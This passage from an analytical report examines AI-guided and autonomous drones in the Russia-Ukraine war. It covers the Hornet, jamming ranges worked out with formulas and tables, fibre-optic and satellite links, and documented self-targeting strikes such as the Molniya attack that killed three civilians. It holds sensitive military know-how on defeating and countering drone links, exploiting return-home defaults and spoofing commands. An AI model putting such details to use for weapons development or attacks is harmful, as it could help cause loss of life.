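The strongest case for AI guidance in 2026 is the Hornet, another of Schmidt's drones. This small propeller-driven aircraft costs about €5,000 and carries a 5-kilogram warhead, according to Forsal.pl's *Ukraina demoluje logistykę Rosjan jak nigdy. To zasługa dronów Hornet* (2026). Ukraine uses it for "middle strikes", attacks well behind the front on supply lorries, fuel tankers and trains. The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* describes the effect on Russian supplies as devastating. Axe, a journalist who covers the war, argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are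 Everywhere* (2026) that AI terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that had disillusioned drone crews a year earlier.

Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War counted 41 Ukrainian mid-range strikes in January 2026, 61 in February and 115 in March, Forsal.pl reports. RSIS (2026) reports 130 in May on logistics vehicles alone. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September, according to 24 Канал's *ВСУ массированно запускают милдстрайк Hornet по россиянам* (2026). The strike and launch counts cover different months, and analysts can assess only the strikes they find evidence of. Dividing strikes by launches would give a success rate of about 4 per cent, but the true rate could be many times higher.

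Even a reliable hit rate for the Hornet would not isolate the effect of its AI. The drone connects through Starlink satellites, which are hard to jam, and Forsal.pl reports that its operator receives a very clear picture until moments before impact. A large part of its advantage may therefore come from a better connection to its human operator. An operator with the call sign Chicago told NV (2026) that he would not credit the rise in efficiency to the Hornet alone. He said crews had also gained experience, refined their tactics, and worked more closely with intelligence units, and decisions took less time.

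Sources disagree about whether the operator or the software chooses a Hornet's target. Forsal.pl describes a video from the Azov corps that shows supervised autonomy, in which the software marks possible targets in green, the operator's choice turns red, and the drone then steers itself. But in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, says Ukraine can send hundreds of these drones towards a general area and use AI to direct them on to targets "as they find them". George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War likewise says, in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, that the Hornet's partial AI guidance lets it select its target independently.

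The two accounts are compatible if the drone can choose its own target but crews usually choose for it. In that case, Ukraine may have the records that everyone else lacks. Comparing the hit rate of Hornets that chose their own targets with that of Hornets whose operators chose for them would give a first estimate of A − S from combat, provided that the two groups faced similar targets and jamming. These separate hit rates do not appear to be public.

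The Hornet's success is also weaker evidence against the sceptics than it seems. The Hornet is a fixed-wing drone that makes mid-range strikes. The manufacturer who called machine vision "raw" in 2025 also said that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, and Shipovich recommended it for mid-range strikes. The new development is that the Hornet hits moving lorries as well as stationary radars. But a lorry on an open road is still a much clearer target than a vehicle under trees, and neither the ministry's trial nor the Hornet campaign addresses Volkov's complaint about forests and puddles.

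That complaint matters more for a fully autonomous weapon than for a supervised one. Once a pilot has marked a truck, the software only has to keep following it, so it matters little whether the software could mistake a puddle for a vehicle. If the software searches alone, the same mistake wastes the drone or causes worse harm. One expert told UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could develop a fault and threaten friendly forces or civilians, and expected operators to remain necessary in the medium term. Software can raise the hit rate of a drone whose pilot picks the target without being good enough to replace the pilot's judgement about what to hit.

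## Does jamming force the targeting decision onto the machine?

Terminal guidance does not help if jamming cuts the link before the pilot has marked a target. In its report on the SESU simulations, Breaking Defense makes a general argument for autonomy from this problem. A robot that needs a person's permission to fire cannot fire when it cannot reach that person. The permission is a tiny message, but the person needs at least one clear picture of the target, and often video, to make an informed decision. Video needs a fast, long-range connection, which the enemy can disrupt by jamming the signal, hacking the network or bombing the transmitter.

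Jamming forces the targeting decision onto the machine if the weapon has no link at any moment between finding its target and losing it. How often that happens depends on how far jammers reach, what could replace the radio link, and whether a person could have chosen the target earlier.

### How far a jammer reaches

A jammer transmits on the frequencies a receiver is tuned to. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) interview a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret, who compares a drone's radio signal to a song. He says his unit can drown out the song with a bigger speaker, or play a second rapper at the same speed so nobody can follow the words.

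Most drones depend on a control link, a video link and satellite navigation. The control link carries commands to a receiver on the drone, and it becomes easier to jam as the drone flies towards the jammer and away from its operator. The video link sends images back to a receiver that is usually far from the jammer, which makes it harder to jam, but video takes much more data than commands do and the drone's transmitter is small. Satellite navigation signals travel about 20,000 km and are extremely faint when they arrive, so even a weak jammer can drown them out over a wide area.

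In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. For the control link, the balance at the drone is therefore

jamming / control signal = (jammer's power / operator's power) × (distance to operator / distance to jammer)²

where "power" means the power that reaches the channel in use. Suppose the link fails when this ratio reaches one, the jammer sits beside the target, and the operator is 10 km away with an equally powerful transmitter. The link then fails halfway. Operators can do better in three ways. With frequency hopping, the radio changes channel many times a second in a pattern that the jammer doesn't know, so the jammer has to spread its power over all the channels. A directional antenna concentrates the operator's power on the drone. A relay drone hovers closer to the target and passes signals on.

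| Control link | Fails at this distance from the jammer | Time left at 100 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed channel | 5 km | 3 minutes |
| Hopping over 100 channels | 0.9 km | 33 seconds |
| Hopping, plus an antenna that sends ten times the power towards the drone | 0.3 km | 11 seconds |
| Hopping, plus a relay drone 3 km from the target | 0.3 km | 10 seconds |

The inputs are invented, but the last three rows are close to the jamming distances that Ukrainian officials and CSIS report. Frequency hopping is cheap, since even hobby radios do it. A directional antenna must stay pointed at the drone, and a relay requires a second aircraft that the enemy can shoot down. Neither army appears to have published how many drones these methods save.

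A jammer with 100 times the power would cancel the benefit of frequency hopping. But powerful jammers need vehicles and generators, and they reveal their position. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst quoted by Laichter and Moroziuk, says that any advantage in this contest is temporary.

Hills, trees and the curve of the earth can break a link even without a jammer. Over perfectly flat ground, a drone at 50 metres can reach a 3-metre mast from about 36 km away. When it descends to 2 metres to strike, the range drops to about 13 km, and a single wood or ridge can block the signal at much shorter distances. A relay helps because it stays high when the attacking drone descends.

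According to Arms Control Wonk's *ON 'FIRMS' Ground*, jamming was the main defence against remotely controlled drones, and a highly effective one, before fibre-optic drones appeared in the summer of 2024. Jamming also protects places without bringing drones down. After Secret's unit set up its system, Russian drones began to fly round the position, and the detour leaves them less range for the attack.

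### Losing the way and losing permission

Jamming can block the satellite navigation a drone uses to determine its position, or it can cut the link through which an operator tells the drone what to attack. These two problems have different remedies.

Visual navigation deals with the first problem. Ukraine's defence ministry says its mid-range drones find their position by comparing camera images of roads, rivers and contours with satellite images loaded before launch, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, can track the drone's position between landmarks, although their errors grow with time. Fog, snow and open water make matching harder, and the ministry gives no accuracy figures.

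A planner selects a fixed target, such as a refinery or a bridge, before launch, so the drone's software only has to navigate to it. *Ukraine accuses SpaceX of crippling drone missions as ties with US worsen* (2026) notes that Starlink, the satellite internet service, doesn't work inside Russia, so the Ukrainian drones that attack its oil industry use other communications. Even with no communications at all, they could hit a refinery that a person had chosen, but nobody could call off the attack if the situation there had changed.

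A long flight through jamming therefore requires onboard target selection only if the target is mobile or unknown at launch.

### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone trails a thin glass thread that carries commands out and clear video back. The operator can look, wait or change targets until impact, however strong the jamming is.

Russia first used fiber-optic drones at scale in August 2024, against Ukrainian troops who had crossed into its Kursk region and depended on one supply road. According to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia did in Kursk, an unprecedented ratio, and withdrew in March 2025. A Ukrainian medic said that the drones watched every route and that supply "just collapsed". The 25 per cent figure includes vehicles lost to all weapons, so it doesn't isolate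 the cable's effect, and a force supplied by a single road would have been vulnerable anyway. Still, humans controlled these drones, jamming could not stop them, and they helped Russia win the campaign.

Ukraine copied the idea, and officials approved more than 80 Ukrainian designs. In 2026, its defence ministry took under four months to deliver 92 per cent of the previous year's total of fibre-optic drones, nearly three times the earlier monthly rate (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*). By September, 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard were fibre-optic, up from about 20 per cent (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*).

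The National Guard is probably not typical. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put the share in April at 32 per cent for Ukraine and 24 per cent for Russia, but did not explain how the figures were obtained. In 24 Канал's *Не на оптоволокні*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov brigade likewise estimated that Russia still flew radio-controlled drones more often than fibre-optic ones on his part of the front. He warned that fibre-optic drones are hard to count because soldiers mostly find them as wreckage or by their cables.

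The same officer said that drones carrying a cable climb less easily, fly more slowly and have a shorter range, and that the cable can snap. Commonly reported ranges are 30 to 40 km. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones fly 50 km on fiber optic cable* reports that the manufacturer Ptashka Drones claims combat strikes at up to 50 km, and Fedorov says Russia began deploying drones with that range in late 2025. A specialist quoted in Ukraine's Arms Monitor's *Drone warfare in Ukraine* recommends fiber-optic drones for a single precise strike, not for 30 or 40 sorties a day.

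The cable has also become expensive. The price of high-quality fibre has risen from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, according to a Financial Times report summarised in UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*. One Ukrainian manufacturer says the cable for a 30 km flight can cost nearly $1,000, twice the $500 assumed earlier for the drone. A simple guidance module costs $150, as much as 5 km of cable. Russia buys in bulk from Chinese suppliers with less regard for price, while Ukrainian firms buy separately through intermediaries.

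Defenders have to physically destroy a fibre-optic drone or cut its cable. Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym* describes a Ukrainian gun turret that detects and tracks incoming drones by itself and fires after an operator presses a button. More than ten units have it. Fibre-optic drones have also succeeded outside Ukraine. Hezbollah has used them to kill Israeli soldiers in Lebanon, where Israel calls them the most serious threat to its forces.

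Neither side seems to have published a hit rate for fibre-optic drones. The best evidence of their value is that both armies keep buying them even though cheaper AI guidance is available. Russia is still finding new uses for them. In November 2026, it stepped up attacks with a fibre-optic version of its Molniya drone that flies at 50 metres and is hard to detect, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

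### Satellite links

A drone flying beyond the reach of a fibre-optic cable can carry a satellite terminal. The terminal's antenna points upwards, so hills and jammers on the ground interfere with it less. A Starlink terminal costs about $300, less than a third of the price of 30 km of fibre.

Both sides have used Starlink to steer drones deep behind the front. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), a summary of a Ukrainian investigation, Russia began fitting terminals to its drones in large numbers in early 2026 and struck targets hundreds of kilometres away. Ukraine complained to SpaceX, which owns Starlink, and within a week SpaceX cut off any terminal in Ukraine moving faster than 72 km/h. Ukrainian drones could avoid that limit by using Starshield, the military version of Starlink.

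On the night of 14 October, SpaceX also limited Starshield terminals to 160 km/h without warning. Units reported disconnections at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense is trying to determine the reason*. One corps told Reuters that its drones could lose the connection for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 km/h. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that Ukraine lost drones worth millions of dollars and cancelled numerous operations before SpaceX lifted the limit a week later. However, restrictions still applied in late November over occupied territory, where the mid-range drones look for targets, according to UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations could make it harder to repel the Russian*.

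The episode was an accidental test of what happens when the link fails, but the result is hard to interpret. Ukraine's interceptor drones largely need Starshield to catch jet-powered Russian drones. According to Institute for the Study of War calculations cited in Cybernews' *Here's how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine's defenses*, the share of jet drones that Ukraine shot down fell from 77 to about 74 per cent during the restrictions. That is a small change over about ten days and could be chance. Fighter jets may also have made up for some of the lost interceptions.

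A signal dropout does less harm to a drone that flies itself than to one flown by hand. If the drone keeps tracking its target, a twenty-second wait loses about 3 per cent of targets that stay exposed for an average of ten minutes.

Ukrainian experts say that Starlink can be jammed, although Elon Musk, who said he had ordered the restriction, also said that it "cannot be jammed or blown up". Serhiy Beskrestnov, a defence ministry adviser, describes a Russian system mounted on six trailers that transmits at the satellites overhead and suppresses service over up to 20 square kilometres, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia using electronic warfare against Starlink satellite communications*. A drone flying at 100 km/h would cross a circle of that area, about 5 km across, in three minutes. Russia would need thousands of these systems to cover occupied Ukraine, which is more than 100,000 square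 kilometres, but it could protect a few junctions and depots. Beskrestnov says that Ukraine finds and destroys the systems.

So far, the supplier has disrupted Ukraine's satellite links more than jamming has. An army with its own satellites would not have that problem, but an enemy able to attack satellites could cause the same disruption on a larger scale.

### Sending less, or asking at another time

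A supervised weapon can work over a very slow link. If jamming leaves a connection of 20 kilobits per second, about a hundredth of what modest live video requires, the drone can still send a small, 20-kilobyte picture of the target in 8 seconds. The operator's reply takes almost no time to send. The drone can also send its picture during a gap in the jamming, or by climbing briefly above the trees.

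A still picture may be enough to tell a tank from a tractor, but it is less useful when the decision depends on behaviour, such as whether people near a lorry are loading shells or stretchers. The scene also changes while the picture is being sent, so the software has to keep tracking the same vehicle until the operator's decision arrives. No army appears to have published a trial comparing decisions made from stills and from video, although one would be cheap to run.

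Marking the target before the link drops is cheaper than controlling the drone by cable and leaves more capacity for explosives. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes intercepted video from a Ukrainian drone that lost its signal several times during its approach but still locked on and attacked.

A drone that loses its link before anyone has marked a target could still search alone and come back to ask. Matthew Corbett, an army intelligence officer and researcher at West Point, proposes this in an article for the Modern War Institute. He starts from commander's intent, the army's practice of telling subordinates what result the commander wants and which tasks are essential, so that they can carry on when they lose contact. A machine's version would be a short list of tasks that it falls back on when jamming cuts it off.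 In his example, a unit sends out drones to find enemy equipment for its artillery:

1. Before launch, the unit loads a list of the enemy systems it most wants to find and the areas where it expects them.
2. Jamming cuts the link. The drones visit the areas in order, navigating by inertial sensors and by comparing the ground with a map.
3. Recognition software scans the video for anything on the list and works out its coordinates.
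4. The drone flies back towards its operator until it regains the link, and reports what it found.
5. People decide what to do about it, and give the drone new tasks.

The machine searches, but a person still authorises the attack. Corbett doesn't estimate how many targets would be lost during the return trip, but the exposure times used earlier allow a rough estimate. If the target is 1 km inside the jammed area, a drone flying at 100 km/h needs 72 seconds to get out and back. With another ten seconds for the decision, it would lose about 13 per cent of targets that stay exposed for ten minutes on average. At 5 km, it would lose 46 per cent. If the average exposure is only twenty seconds, it would lose nearly every target at either distance. Artillery could fire at the reported coordinates so that the drone doesn't have to fly back, provided that the target hasn't moved.

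### When no answer comes

If a weapon never regains contact, the cautious default is to turn back or abort. Laichter and Moroziuk report that Secret's unit exploits this default in Russian drones that return to the last place where they had a good signal. The unit jams a drone until it turns back, stops jamming until it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel.

An army can make a drone's default response to jamming harder to exploit. The drone could continue through the jammed area on visual navigation and try again on the other side, or choose unpredictably among several routes home. Neither option requires it to attack without approval. A failed mission may use up only a battery charge if the drone is reusable, but a one-way drone that cannot land is lost.

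An enemy can also send false commands over the link. Secret's unit has done this to Russian drones by posing as their operator, and one command made them disconnect and fall. A weapon with no receiver is immune to this, but encryption that verifies who sent a command offers much of the same protection while keeping the operator.

The other default is to attack targets authorised in advance, such as military lorries on a certain stretch of road during the next hour. The drone then chooses which lorry to attack, and it is fully autonomous while the link is down.

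Corbett's proposal could also leave the targeting decision to the machine. The drone in his example never needed to fire, but he accepts that its task could have been to destroy what it found. He thinks specific, closed tasks would keep people part of the kill chain, but their only part would be writing the list of tasks. *Synthesized Command & Control* similarly recommends building commanders' intentions and limits into the software in place of occasional human intervention.

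When Corbett wrote his proposal, no single military system had all the abilities it needed. Ukraine's mid-range drones now seem to have most of them. According to the Ukrainian defence ministry, an operator flies the drone to a designated grid square, where onboard software takes over navigation, recognises military equipment, marks a target and puts the drone into a dive. In that description, the ministry doesn't mention an operator confirming the choice or give figures for correct or mistaken attacks.

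### Missions that must stay silent

Even when a radio link would work, using it can be dangerous. A drone that transmits video can reveal its approach, and a crew that transmits commands can reveal its position, which matters in a war where brigades lose drone operators so quickly. The need for radio silence is therefore a separate reason for autonomy, one that better resistance to jamming doesn't remove.

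A drone controlled by cable needs no radio link, but its range is limited by the cable. The Azov officer considers radio-controlled drones harder than cable-controlled ones to use for ambushes, in which a drone waits beside a road. A crew using radio can also put its antenna some distance from its shelter.

At longer range, a weapon keeping radio silence could still receive an order to abort from a distant station or a satellite, because receiving a signal does not reveal the weapon. The commander could stop the mission if, for example, friendly troops had moved into the area, but could not approve a particular target, because the weapon would have to transmit a picture of it. Sending data in a short burst over a narrow beam reduces the risk of detection, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how well the enemy can detect transmissions.

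### What is left for the machine to choose

| Mission | How a person can still select the target |
| --- | --- |
| Any target within about 30 km of the crew | By cable, or by marking it before the link drops |
| Fixed target at any distance | Before launch |
| Moving target far behind the front, satellite link available | From a picture or video |
| Moving target far behind the front, no link | Only by class, area and time |
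| Moving target beyond cable range, weapon must not transmit | Only by class, area and time |

Only the cases in the last two rows and some short-range missions require the weapon to select its own target. These short-range missions are the ones where jamming cuts off the pilot's view early, the target moves quickly and no cable-controlled drone is available. A better supply of cable would make them less common.

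Nobody publishes a count of missions by type, but production and launch figures allow a rough estimate. Ukraine plans to build at least three million FPV drones in 2026, or about 8,200 a day. *Number of Russian drones on front lines has nearly quadrupled* reports that Russia used more than 9,600 drones along the front on one day that autumn, up from about 2,500 a year earlier. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets over three months, or about 110 a day, which is equivalent to 1.3 per cent of its planned FPV production. If other mid-range models tripled that number, the share would be about 4 per cent. Most Hornets probably have a working satellite link and some attack fixed targets, so missions that need onboard target selection appear to make up no more than a few per cent of Ukraine's drone use. The main gap in this estimate is the unknown number of short-range flights that jamming ends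 before the pilot finds a target.

These few missions can matter far more than their number suggests. RSIS credits the mid-range campaign with tilting the war in Ukraine's favour, and notes that in May 2026 Russia recorded its first monthly net loss of territory in years. If Ukraine permanently lost its satellite links over occupied territory, most attacks on moving lorries there would become missions in which no one can approve a target.

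In such a mission, a weapon that waits for approval hits nothing, so S is zero and the gap A − S equals whatever the autonomous weapon can achieve. That could be large on a road full of military lorries, or negative if the software often picks the wrong targets. The missions cancelled in October suggest that Ukraine was not ready to let its drones choose targets, although the crews also relied on Starshield for navigation and may have cancelled for that reason.

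## What have weapons that choose their own targets achieved in combat?

Since about 2020, people have reported a handful of cases in which a weapon chose its own target on the ground. These cases should be the best evidence of what an army gains by removing the human, provided it is clear whether the weapon was fully autonomous and what the attack achieved.

| Case | Evidence that software chose the target | Evidence of the effect |
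| --- | --- | --- |
| Kargu-2 quadcopters, Libya | Weak. UN experts described how the weapon worked, but no particular attack | Weak. Several weapons caused the casualties together |
| Ten Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut, about 2024 | Fair. One developer's account | Weak. Drones saw bodies and a truck afterwards |
| Russian V2U, since 2025 | Fair for early versions, which a pilot could also fly. Better for later ones | Weak. Reports of single attacks |
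| Russian Molniya with AI, Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Good that nobody was steering. Disputed who chose the target | Good for one strike, which missed. Almost nothing for the rest |

The table leaves out Ukraine's Hornet because sources disagree about whether its operators or its software choose the targets.

### Libya

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target, became famous in March 2021, when a UN panel of experts reported on the civil war in Libya. The panel said that forces allied with the government in Tripoli broke out of the city and pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study from the International Committee of the Red Cross, reproduces the key passage. In it, the panel wrote that uncrewed aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down the troops and their supply convoys,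 and that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

That sentence describes what the weapon could do without a link to an operator, not what it did in a particular attack. An operator can also fly the Kargu-2 by hand. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from West Point's Lieber Institute, describes only a "possible use" and notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could carry out autonomous strikes, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

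The military effect is just as unclear. The panel, as quoted by the ICRC, said Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties", but it attributed these to uncrewed aircraft and autonomous weapons together. The attackers also had heavy guns and rocket launchers, and they jammed Haftar's own drones. Nobody can say what share of the losses the Kargu-2 caused, let alone what share was due to its software.

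### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

The Ukrainian case became public on 10 June 2026, about two years after the event, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces released ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. He said the drones were to fly 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets.

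Nobody could see the drones' video or call them back. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Afterwards, the soldiers sent piloted drones to look at the area. According to 24 Канал, he summed up the result as a couple of soldiers and one truck.

If the account is accurate, this was a fully autonomous attack, with pre-authorisation covering everything in one area. But the account comes from a man who builds such systems, and no video of the attack is public. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, writes in Salon that reports of pre-programming raise doubts about whether the drones chose their targets independently. The piloted drones showed only the aftermath, in one of the most heavily shelled parts of the front, so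 something else could have killed the soldiers or destroyed the truck.

Taken at face value, the result is still the closest thing to a hit rate for drones that choose their own targets. If each drone could attack only once and "a couple" means two, between one and three of the ten hit something. With three hits in ten, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. That range includes the hit rates of both typical FPV pilots (15 per cent) and skilled ones (40 per cent).

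The test shows even less than this, because nobody has reported how many Russians were in the area. If there were only two soldiers and a truck, the drones found everything and the other seven had nothing to attack, but if there were fifty soldiers, the drones missed nearly all of them. The software also had an easy task. The army had set it to attack whatever it found, so it did not have to tell Russian soldiers from Ukrainian ones or from civilians, which a drone would need to do in most other places.

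### The V2U

Russia's V2U, a catapult-launched, propeller-driven drone with a 2.9 kg warhead, has flown far more often. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known use in combat to February 2025, in the Sumy region. By mid-May, Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, thought Russia was flying 30 to 50 a day. Even 50 a day would be about 2 per cent of the roughly 2,500 drones Russia used daily that autumn.

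The evidence that the V2U is autonomous comes from captured drones. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes Ukraine's military intelligence agency, which called the drone's key feature "its ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The agency also found that an operator could take over and fly it manually through the mobile phone network, using a Ukrainian SIM card (Kohanets, *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*). Some of the early attacks may therefore have had a pilot. The case for autonomy is stronger for the V2Us that Ukraine recovered in late 2025, which no longer had the communications equipment an operator would need (McAuliffe, Salon).

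The attack described in most detail happened in May 2025 in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us formed a circle above the village and then dived towards a cluster of vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. Their wings had different colours, which he thought helped the drones recognise each other.

Long War Journal suggests two reasons why software might have chosen this target. The software may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides drive them. If Russia wanted to hit soldiers, the attack wasted up to seven drones, and an operator who saw one picture of the market could have prevented that. The software worked as intended if Russia wanted to hit whatever was there. Nobody outside Russia knows which instructions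 the drones had.

Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says it is hard to judge how useful the V2U's autonomous targeting is. Software can easily recognise armoured vehicles because they look distinctive, but armies now keep most of them away from the front. That leaves vans and cars, which look civilian until soldiers get out. The article describes resistance to jamming as the drone's main strength, but this resistance comes from navigating by camera, which the V2U could also do if a person had chosen the target. Ukrainian interceptor drones have shot down some V2Us.

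### The strike of 6 July 2026

In 2026 Russia put similar equipment on the Molniya, one of its cheapest drones. It is a small aeroplane made of plywood, aluminium tubes and foam that carries up to 5 kg of explosive for 30 to 60 km, according to 24 Канал. On 1 July, Beskrestnov described one that had hit a Ukrainian site with only a camera and a computer on board. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that he had previously seen this arrangement only on the V2U. Two days later he said that Russia had begun using such Molniyas in large numbers over the southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia.

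The best-documented attack came on 6 July. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reconstructs it from interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage:

1. Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station in the city.
2. The drone followed landmarks by comparing its camera images with pictures of the terrain stored on board. It flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted a radio signal, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's investigation.
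3. Near the station, the software picked an aim point by itself, most likely the propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise.
4. The drone failed to get round a building next to the station, as The Insider reports. It struck a wall and exploded.

The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

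The most thoroughly investigated attack by a self-targeting drone missed its target. One miss is very little evidence of how often these drones miss, and it doesn't show that a pilot would have done better. A pilot with clear video might have steered round the building, but could easily have lost the picture that low over a city if the video came by radio.

### What the wreckage shows

Investigators based their conclusion on three kinds of evidence, which support different parts of it.

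The drones had no antennas. This is good evidence that nobody was steering them or could have called them off, especially since defenders picked up no transmissions. But it doesn't show how they found their targets, because a drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either.

The drones also carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. On its own, the module seems to be weaker evidence than that, because the same computer can run a drone's visual navigation, and Ukrainian intelligence found one in a Russian cruise missile in August. The electronics also appear to vary among AI-equipped Molniyas. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome,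 invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* describes a recovered one with a different board.

The most direct evidence is the module's code, which was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read which types of object the software would recognise and attack. That would settle whether the drone could choose an aim point, but the code is not public, and outsiders have to rely on what Ukrainian officials say about it. The officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in Kramer's article.

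### Was it fully autonomous?

Many news reports treated the strike as the first of its kind. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. But Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". McAuliffe calls this a "less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting" than the V2U's, because people had selected the petrol station and the software chose only the aim point.

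They disagree mainly about what counts as the target. If it was the petrol station, people selected it before launch, as they would for a cruise missile, but if it was a propane tank, the software selected it. In either case, nobody could stop the attack after launch, so people were out of the loop.

McAuliffe's description is more useful for judging whether the software gave Russia an advantage in combat. A petrol station does not move, so an operator could have marked the propane tanks on a satellite picture before launch, and a drone that navigates by matching pictures could have aimed at that spot. Letting the software choose may have made the drone more accurate in the last few metres, and it saved someone from having to mark the tanks. But a person could have chosen the same target in advance.

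Beskrestnov says that an operator can also tell the same kind of drone to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it sees, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). The software would then choose which building to hit. He also says that V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, so Russia may have been practising on a type of target that its software recognises easily.

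### The figures that are missing

sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units first shot down AI-equipped Molniyas in late June 2026, and that Russia typically launches up to ten of them at various times of day. Soldiers told its author that the drones were hard to detect and destroy. The article, which promotes the maker of the interceptors, doesn't say how many drones the defenders shot down or how many got through, so it can't be used to calculate a hit rate. McAuliffe writes that there are no reliable estimates even of how many drones with autonomous functions either side has used.

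Many Ukrainian units find drones by their radio signals, and Beskrestnov warned in July that a drone detector "no longer saves you". Defenders will therefore fail to notice some radio-silent drones that miss or crash in a field. If they divide the number they shot down by the number they noticed, they will overestimate the share they stopped.

Russia is in a much better position to measure the software's effect, because it flies several versions of the Molniya. The piloted and self-targeting versions have nearly the same airframe and warhead, so if Russia sent both against similar targets, the results would give A − R in the earlier notation. To find A − S, Russia would need a third group, in which the drone flies itself and a person chooses the exact target, before launch or over a link. Early V2Us could have flown both ways.

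With the invented hit rates used earlier, 60 per cent for supervised drones and 65 per cent for autonomous ones, such a trial would need about 1,500 flights in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Ten quadcopters were too few. At 30 to 50 flights a day, V2U crews would reach the combined total of 3,000 flights in two to three and a half months. Russia has probably flown enough of these drones to know the answer, if anyone recorded the results.

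### Why there are so few cases

Armies have used few weapons that choose their own targets, perhaps because their own rules forbid them, the technology isn't ready, or it performs badly. The reason differs between Ukraine and Russia.

The ten-drone test in Ukraine was not repeated because the rules in force bar AI from making the final decision to strike, according to 24 Канал. McAuliffe describes a defence ministry requirement that people verify targets in the "final stages of interception". Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 21st regiment of unmanned systems says that his side does not use drones that select and hit targets without an operator, and that even its most modern drones only help operators. Kokhanovskyy now works on automatic interception of Shahed drones, and a person still has to confirm each attack. When asked, he said he would very much like such systems to work fully autonomously.

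The rule has not prevented all testing. Mykhailo Fedorov, by then the former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a drone in occupied Crimea that chooses its targets with no radio link to a pilot. He gave no results, and Meduza reports no known deaths. It isn't clear whether the tests had an exemption or whether officials read the rule as covering only regular operations. Some equipment already in service could also do more than crews normally use it for. Soldiers of the Khartiia brigade told 24 Канал that their Bumblebee drones can work with or without a pilot.

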